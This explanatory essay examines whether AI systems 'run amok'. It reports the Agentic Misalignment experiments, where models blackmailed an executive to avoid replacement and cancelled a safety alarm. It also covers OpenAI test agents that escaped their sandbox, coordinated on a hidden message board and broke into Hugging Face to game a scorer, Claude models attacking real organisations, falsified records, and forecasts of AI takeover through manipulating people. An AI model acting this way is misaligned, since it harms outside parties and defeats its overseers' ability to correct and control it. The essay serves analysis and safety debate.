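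LeCun is therefore right that designers can remove the incentive, provided that the penalty is large and reaches the intended behaviour. The second condition is harder to meet, because a training process can penalise resistance only if a person or program recognises it. LeCun also expects engineers to find and correct such problems, as they did with earlier machines. Airbus dealt with the fault on Qantas Flight 72 this way. This approach works when engineers can see a failure and are still able to make the next version. The people who worry most about AI think that the worst failures might go unnoticed and leave engineers unable to make another version.

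### Models that blackmailed an executive

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known experiment on whether language models would act against the people they work for. They gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers the job of managing e-mail at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model was instructed to promote the competitiveness of American industry. It then received e-mails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model with another at 5 p.m., and that this executive was having an affair.

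Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Others rarely did. OpenAI's o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario and blackmailed the executive in about 1 per cent of runs of an adapted one. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers admitted was very contrived, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alarm that would have brought help.

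Lynch and colleagues varied the scenario to find out what caused the blackmail. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the company's plans and the model's goal, the blackmail almost disappeared. When they kept only the threat, and told the models that their replacements would have the same goal, many still resorted to blackmail. In a separate scenario, a conflict of goals without any threat of replacement led some models to leak secret plans to a competitor. Explicitly telling the models not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it.

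These results support the prediction that models will sometimes act to avoid replacement, but they only partly fit the usual explanation, which is that a model tries to stay in use as a means to achieving its goal. A successor with the same goal should do just as well, so the model would have no reason to resist it. Models that resisted anyway may have been imitating people who are about to lose their jobs, or computers in novels. If so, the behaviour would be easier to train away than the instrumental argument suggests, because imitation comes from what a model has read rather than from having a goal.

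Anthropic's newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this test. The company reported a rate close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. This improvement is hard to interpret because models may behave better when they recognize a test. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes remarked that it was in a test, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved more often in some of their tests.

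Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related but more general complaint about the alignment tests that companies report. It is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the test, because reward hacking would produce the same good scores.

In other experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, although researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to keep running or just to finish their work.

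### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this as a new word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee called Nim in the hope of similar results, later reviewed the video recordings and found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to its teachers' signs. The field had relied too much on striking anecdotes, and on researchers who were fond of their animals and wanted them to succeed.

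Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in research on AI. They objected to studies that reported a few dramatic transcripts, lacked comparison conditions, or described models with words such as "scheming" without a theory of what would count as scheming. They asked for better experiments but did not claim that the danger was imaginary.

*Agentic Misalignment* meets some of these standards. Its rates come from repeated runs, and its comparison conditions show that the blackmail depended on the threat and the conflict. It is weaker on the problem that ruined Nim's results, because the experimenters may have supplied the answer. A mailbox that contains little besides a replacement plan, a deadline and an affair practically suggests blackmail. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they knew of no such case in real use at the time. The break-ins of 2026, by contrast, reached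 the systems of real companies.

The comparison with apes also has a limit. Whether Nim had learned a language depended on what he understood, so a prompted sign was not evidence that he had. But a blackmail letter from a model can cause harm even if the model sent it because the situation resembled a thriller. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what models can do when a situation prompts them than of how often real work will prompt them.

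Even rare failures might matter, though people who worry about AI disagree about how much. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an essay for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90 per cent confident that current AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but believed that the few remaining inputs could create more than a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistently bad goals, and that the main effect of rare failures is to make such AIs more likely.

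Cotton-Barratt's answer is more persuasive for this argument. An agent that acted against its users once in a million tasks would do so a thousand times in a billion tasks, and some of those cases could be deadly. But defeating people's attempts at correction takes sustained effort. If a harmful episode ends with the task, and the next copy of the model has no memory of it and does not continue it, the episode is more like the inconsistent failures in the Hot Mess study than like a machine that persistently resists its owners.

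### Whether anyone could still correct the machine

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in detail that the company's own models could not yet cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. It says that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment running through a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model did try something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm in most cases, though the company is less sure of this where the misalignment is both pervasive and unknown. The company also admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very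 low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

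The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. The reasoning relies on the model's still-limited abilities. That can be a sound reason to consider the model safe today, but it is little evidence that the safeguards would contain a more capable one.

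There are signs that models are becoming more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, considered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models are helping to build their successors faster, a safety argument that relies on limited capabilities will stop being valid sooner.

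Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano co-authored the OpenAI study with the reversed reward, now runs the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American army. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and said it would be lower, but still exceptionally high, if governments slowed development down.

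Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10 per cent. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that he also saw a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows progress. If both estimates rest on the same assumptions, Christiano thinks such a system would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of taking over, so it might instead do what people asked. But he also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

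On Christiano's account, a machine would not need physical force to stop people from correcting it. In a lecture quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he suggested that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, people in the street might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government or technology company abusing its power. The off switch would still work, but the people in charge of it would be arguing about whether to use it. This is plausible because people already disagree in this way without a machine's involvement, but it is hard to test in advance.

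METR judged the models of last July, while Christiano is forecasting the next three years, so their views are compatible. Both hold that current alignment methods offer little assurance. Christiano's forecast also assumes that capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to monitor and restrain them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a widening gap between capability and control, but concede that nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. Christiano's percentages are therefore one well-informed person's judgement. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues were less pessimistic on average, though they were judging a differently defined event. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to slow the spread of AI, would doubt the three-year timeline.

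How severe the harm would be is a separate question. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. Even if nobody died, he thinks, a takeover would end human self-determination. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that losing control would not necessarily lead to extinction, because people live in many places and conditions, and some could adapt or recover after a disaster that wrecked governments and economies. But a technology can run amok in the strong sense on a far smaller scale, if one agent works around its owner's attempts to stop it and does serious damage before somebody succeeds. That requires neither superintelligence nor a plan to take over the world.

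## AI agents that broke into real systems, and whether they ran amok

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The break-in is one of the best-documented cases of AI agents harming an outside company against their developer's wishes, and people still disagree about whether the agents "went rogue" or "ran amok".

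### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Agents were instructed to use only that flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to see everything the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

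From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents. On the evening of 8 July, one that was stuck on its task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organisations work on AI safety.

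Agents exploited flaws in software that the test environment relied on, reached the internet, and then got into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. On 11 July, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined in. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access to several groups of servers.

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took passwords and other credentials. They also copied some private data to public pages. On the way, they used a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and someone's account with another company. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to the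 public models it hosts.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but others went on attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July and gained administrator control of part of them.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

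Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had broken in.

There had been signs for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching parts of the internet it was not allowed to access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew wider attention to that decision.

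On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal software service and it failed. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt it. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident had not realised that the agents were communicating on a board or why it mattered.

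OpenAI also had programs that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

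### Why the agents did it

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and the investigators could read it. Saying that an agent "wanted" or "believed" something is shorthand for what it wrote in that reasoning and what it then did.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be hacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

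The agents rarely gave up. They worked out the correct answers within hours, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. They therefore looked for ways to make a dishonest answer pass as an honest one. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn more about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

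The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their method, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI, another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission.

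Objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person. At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to join it, and OpenAI found others that withdrew. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

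This evidence casts doubt on some of the early reporting, including the suggestion by Fortune (2026) in July that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. It is more consistent with a comment in the same article from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were mostly looking for information, and some avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's servers.

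But trying to get a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help others. One agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run early. It concluded "Sacrifice rational" after other agents pressed it to go ahead.

OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. In rare cases, the agents had also cooperated through channels that OpenAI had not approved, and training reinforced that too. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and sometimes earned rewards. The attack was therefore an extreme case of reward hacking.

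### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 records of agents' work with the reasoning intact. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and the company could redact any non-public information. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

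A more serious problem is that there was too much material for any team to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had lied.

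Some findings are therefore much more reliable than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, and the quoted reasoning comes directly from the records. The counts of motives depend on an AI's classifications, which the investigators did not have time to inspect closely. Their evidence that agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer but seldom thought about deceiving people has a similar weakness. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

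The investigation also covered only the period up to 13 July and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, for which we have only OpenAI's account.

### The four Claude incidents

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its agents' role, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

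All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises and it did. In each incident, Claude models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic found no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

The models made different mistakes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
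- An internal research model lost contact with its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete replica, and broke into other organisations' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
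- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought instead that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly continued their tasks.

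The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the result of each action from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this after only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route.

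A fifth case, which Anthropic did not include in this assessment, makes the faulty configuration look less important. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for at least eight weeks.

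### Random error or a steady wrong goal

The Hot Mess study found that models' failures become less consistent the longer they work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, yet their failures were mostly consistent, in a pattern that random errors would not produce. The failures came overwhelmingly from impossible tasks, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. When OpenAI closed one route out of the test environment, agents in the next run found another.

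But the 700 attackers did not act independently of one another. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay in Cybernetic Forests by the writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, points out that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model run many times, which might repeat one mistake a thousand times. The agents could also read each other's messages, so the number that joined is better evidence of how readily they followed one another than of how often one would start an attack by itself. At least two agents started message boards separately on 8 July, five hours apart, so the idea did not depend on a single unlikely event. However, both ran on models from the same company, and the research model had trained while an earlier board existed.

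Anthropic's experiments are better for this purpose because it could run each test separately. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. If we score a harmful run 1 and a harmless run 0, the Hot Mess study's error-incoherence is the share of harmless runs, or about 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. Mythos 5's failures were therefore mostly consistent, although consistency alone does not show what the model was aiming at. The newer models' failures were rarer and less predictable.

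Anthropic came closer to testing for a goal when it told its internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay with this instruction, the model gave up within four steps after the target machine went down. A model that wanted to break into other companies would have had no reason to accept this offer. The research model seems to have been trying to finish its task, and to have kept going partly because it had no acceptable way to stop.

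Restraint was much less reliable. The internal model stopped its attack when it identified a real company, but it did so within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of Anthropic's replays of that moment. Reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise stopped the harmful behaviour 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three steps earlier.

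The best explanation for the OpenAI incident is therefore that the agents had a steady but narrow wrong goal of passing the test, whether or not they had done the task. They varied much more in whether they had scruples and whether they acted on them. A better experiment would run agents separately, with no message board, on tasks they cannot complete. Researchers would tell some agents that any correct answer will pass, and others that reporting that the task is impossible will earn full marks. If the break-ins were random errors, they should be about as common in both groups as among agents with the original instructions. If the agents wanted a passing score, the break-ins should almost disappear. If the break-ins continued even when an honest report earned full marks, training had probably left the agents with a habit of probing systems or with some other goal.

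Outsiders cannot currently do this with the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has locked it away. Wijk and colleagues could not question it either.

Unlike an ordinary failure, the attack also did not end with the task. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. The messages and files outlasted the agents that wrote them, so no single agent needed a long memory or a long-term plan.

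### Whether the agents "went rogue"

The cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." Woodward thought the system did what OpenAI had asked, and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied in the same article that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI had intended, as long as the word did not imply malice.

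The evidence published in August supports Hobbhahn. OpenAI had told the agents which method to use, and many of them wrote that they were going beyond it. Woodward is right that the agents showed no sign of hostility towards OpenAI or Hugging Face, but a technology can run amok without being hostile.

The attack meets the four conditions, though some less clearly than others. Taking a company's private code and passwords does it serious harm, even though nobody was hurt and the known harm was much smaller than Knight Capital's loss. The agents' own operation caused the harm, since no person chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI did not intend it. OpenAI also failed to stop the attack in time. It began shutting down the tests on the day it noticed the agents' activity in its own systems.

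The fourth condition is the most doubtful, because of what OpenAI already knew. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing before the August reports appeared, blamed the incident on the company's sloppiness and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". If its leaders expected agents to attack outsiders and ran the test anyway, they were like the factory owner who knows about the smoke. The staff who let the June run continue also knew that agents were moving through the company's network. But that intrusion was into OpenAI's own systems, and nothing published so far shows that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue.

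Newport also argued that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened, since OpenAI had built these systems to hack. That argument was reasonable when the public knew only that a model had planned an attack and a program had carried it out. But it does not explain why hundreds of supposedly isolated agents divided up the work and gave up their own chances of success to help each other.

The agents also ran amok in the strong sense, if we take their goal to be passing the test without doing the task. OpenAI opposed that goal, and the agents kept finding new ways to pursue it. OpenAI wanted high scores as a measure of hacking skill, and scores gained by cheating don't measure that, so it opposed the goal and not just the method.

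The Claude cases are less clear. Opus 4.7's attack counts as running amok in the weak sense if the loss of the company's data was serious. Mythos 5 did less damage, as far as is known. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed its package belonged to security firms checking new software. But its behaviour was closer to the strong sense, because it tried one way after another to publish the package, and even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account.

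The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts most of the sceptics' facts but thinks they draw the wrong lesson. In July, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". In *Going rogue*, Häggström replies that this isn't reassuring, because an AI can be dangerous while pursuing the goal it was given, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine is harmless until it invents a goal of its own. But Häggström was only partly right to describe the models as still trying to maximise their scores. The agents that ruined their own attempts in order to help others were not maximising their own scores. They had picked up the aim of helping others from training or from each other, without OpenAI giving it to them.

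Cotra went further, saying in an interview published as Dwarkesh's *Ajeya Cotra* that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot. It is certainly a warning about tests run without normal safeguards, but it is less certain how much it tells us about everyday use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and controls that its customers get. Even so, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can expect rare behaviour, and in this case one agent's request for help was enough to start the rest.

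Salvaggio had read the August reports and still rejects the word "rogue". Salvaggio calls the models "off leash" because OpenAI, in this account, had turned off the safety mechanisms, set impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left a route to the internet. The claim about safety mechanisms is overstated, because OpenAI had removed some safeguards but had not trained the models to obey every request, and some agents did refuse. The rest fairly explains why the attack happened, but it doesn't show that the agents were under control. Boeing's decisions explain why MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots still could not stop it. Salvaggio's deeper worry is that talk of rogue machines lets the people who made these decisions avoid responsibility. That objection is to how people use the word and doesn't dispute the description of what the agents did.

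## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm

Salvaggio's worry about the word "rogue" points to the strongest moral objection to saying that technology runs amok. Sentences such as "the car went out of control" and "the agents went rogue" leave out the people who designed the machine, paid for it and decided to switch it on. People who hear such sentences often enough may stop asking who those people were.

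The word "responsible" adds to the confusion because it can mean either causing harm or having to answer for it. A storm can be responsible for a broken roof only in the first sense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (July 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that two of its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The models did cause the attack, but "blamed" suggests that they also have to answer for it, which a model cannot do.

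### Whether the language shields companies

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks this way of talking benefits OpenAI. If people believe the models have intentions of their own, Khlaaf argues, the company avoids blame and can present its products as unstoppable, when Khlaaf says it "didn't do the basics".

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, law professor Klonick (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's first announcement. Klonick thought the apology doubled as an advertisement, because it described OpenAI's own failure with awe, as the work of models so capable that they had broken out of a test. OpenAI even gave Hugging Face access to the same models for its defence. Klonick did not think OpenAI had staged the attack, but thought the awed tone could also help it sell shares.

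Klonick worried that lawmakers would then try to solve the wrong problem. The day after the announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The law would have done little about this attack, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but did not know it needed to. On PBS, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, read out a note in which an agent had called the attack "arguably unauthorized". He said OpenAI should have had a monitoring system looking for statements like that.

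OpenAI was more candid in a later report, published in August. The report still began with models that "circumvented controls", but it soon added that they were "operating under reduced safeguards" and described the warnings that staff had missed. A company can therefore use dramatic language and still disclose its mistakes, though many readers see only the headline.

Some experimental evidence suggests that wording affects blame. In 2010 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read about a restaurant fire that began when a diner's napkin caught a candle. Some read that the diner had knocked the candle over, others that the candle had toppled. The first group blamed the diner more and wanted her to pay roughly a third more towards the damage. The fire didn't involve a machine, and the readers had only a short report, so the effect may be weaker when there is a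 long public investigation. But the study supports the suggestion in The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* that word choices can shift responsibility from a company to its AI.

The Verge was writing about a blog post in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as a series of "civilizations". Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that Patel described frustration, sacrifice and death although nothing showed that the agents felt emotions or understood mortality. Patel replied that some behaviour is hard to understand without words for intention and collaboration. Goedecke goes further in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, arguing that treating AI systems as human-like is a much better way to predict what they will do.

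Patel and Goedecke have a point about prediction, for the same reason that Dennett's intentional stance works on a chess program. But a word that helps predict behavior doesn't settle who is to blame for it. People explain what a dog did by saying it wanted the sausages, and still make its owner pay for them. "Civilization" is harder to defend than "wanted" because it suggests a society with a right to run itself and adds little to the prediction.

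### Johnson and Verdicchio's argument

The objection is older than these incidents. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) traced much of the public's fear of AI to two mistakes.

One confusion is about autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on a list of criteria. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, while another picks the first alphabetically or uses a random number. The second version is more autonomous only in the sense that what it does depends on its code and data while it runs, without anyone stepping in. People who hear the word "autonomous" may imagine a machine with free will and interests of its own, which no programming could restrain.

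The other mistake is what Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness, the failure to see the people whose decisions make an AI system what it is. These people fund the research, write the instructions, connect the hardware and decide where to use the system. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore want "AI system" to mean the program together with the people and institutions around it. They apply this to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off. A robot built for chess cannot kill anyone unless somebody has given it an arm that can hold a knife and the software to control it. In their view, whoever releases such a robot is responsible for what it does.

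Johnson and Verdicchio argue that a machine's behaviour always stays within limits set by its program and its moving parts. People can't predict a robot vacuum cleaner's path, but they know it will not fly. Similarly, a Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn new kinds of action, such as getting into online bank accounts. The argument is a good response to stories in which a machine acquires a weapon out of nowhere, but it is a less convincing reason to think that people will stay in control. An agent that can write and run its own code has far wider limits. OpenAI's agents stayed within what a computer connected to the internet can do, but that included breaking into another company.

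Johnson and Verdicchio also concede that people build autonomous machines so that they do not have to watch them, and that an owner who is not watching cannot know what the machine is reacting to. Even if human decisions fully explain how a machine became dangerous, there may therefore be nobody able to stop it when it does harm.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with some machines there may be nobody to blame. Matthias was writing about programs that go on learning after they leave the factory. The argument has four steps:

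1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. With a learning machine, there will be cases in which neither the maker nor the user could have foreseen or controlled what it did.
3. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. Some harms will therefore have nobody to blame.

In one of Matthias's hypothetical examples, Sony's robot dog, AIBO, learns by trial and error that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Matthias thought nobody could have foreseen this. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the people who gave the robot the ability to gallop and a reason to save power should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

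They are surely right about the dog. Anyone who puts a moving machine in a family home can predict that it might run into a child, even though the designers could not have predicted the gallop. Blame usually requires foresight of the kind of harm, not of the exact way it will happen. The attack on Hugging Face does not fall into a responsibility gap either. OpenAI could not have known which company its agents would attack, but it was testing how well they could hack and had seen earlier agents leave their permitted area.

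The first step is also too simple, because people can be to blame for putting themselves in a position where they have no control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but chose to drink and then to drive. A company makes the same sort of choice when it releases a machine it cannot predict in a place where a mistake could kill someone. On this reply, the company is to blame for releasing the machine.

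The reply works only if deploying the machine was unreasonable given what people knew. Every new drug and aircraft carries some unknown risk, and a maker that tests carefully, warns its customers and watches for trouble may still injure somebody without having done anything wrong. The Qantas dive in 2008 comes close to such a case, because Airbus's checks had all missed the flaw. But the flight computers did not learn, so if this was a responsibility gap, learning did not cause it. Such gaps therefore exist, but they are narrower than Matthias suggested, and they existed before AI.

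Large organisations more often face a different problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that each one's share of the blame looks small. One team writes the test, another runs the network, a third is on call when an alarm goes off, and a manager who understands none of these details sets the deadline. Many people could have foreseen or prevented part of the trouble, but nobody had the job of putting the parts together. It is often fairest to blame the senior people who could have given somebody that job.

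### Liability without blame

Under strict liability, a court can make somebody pay for a harm without finding anyone to blame. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water broke through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not known about the shafts, but the House of Lords still made him pay, on the principle that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it at their own risk.

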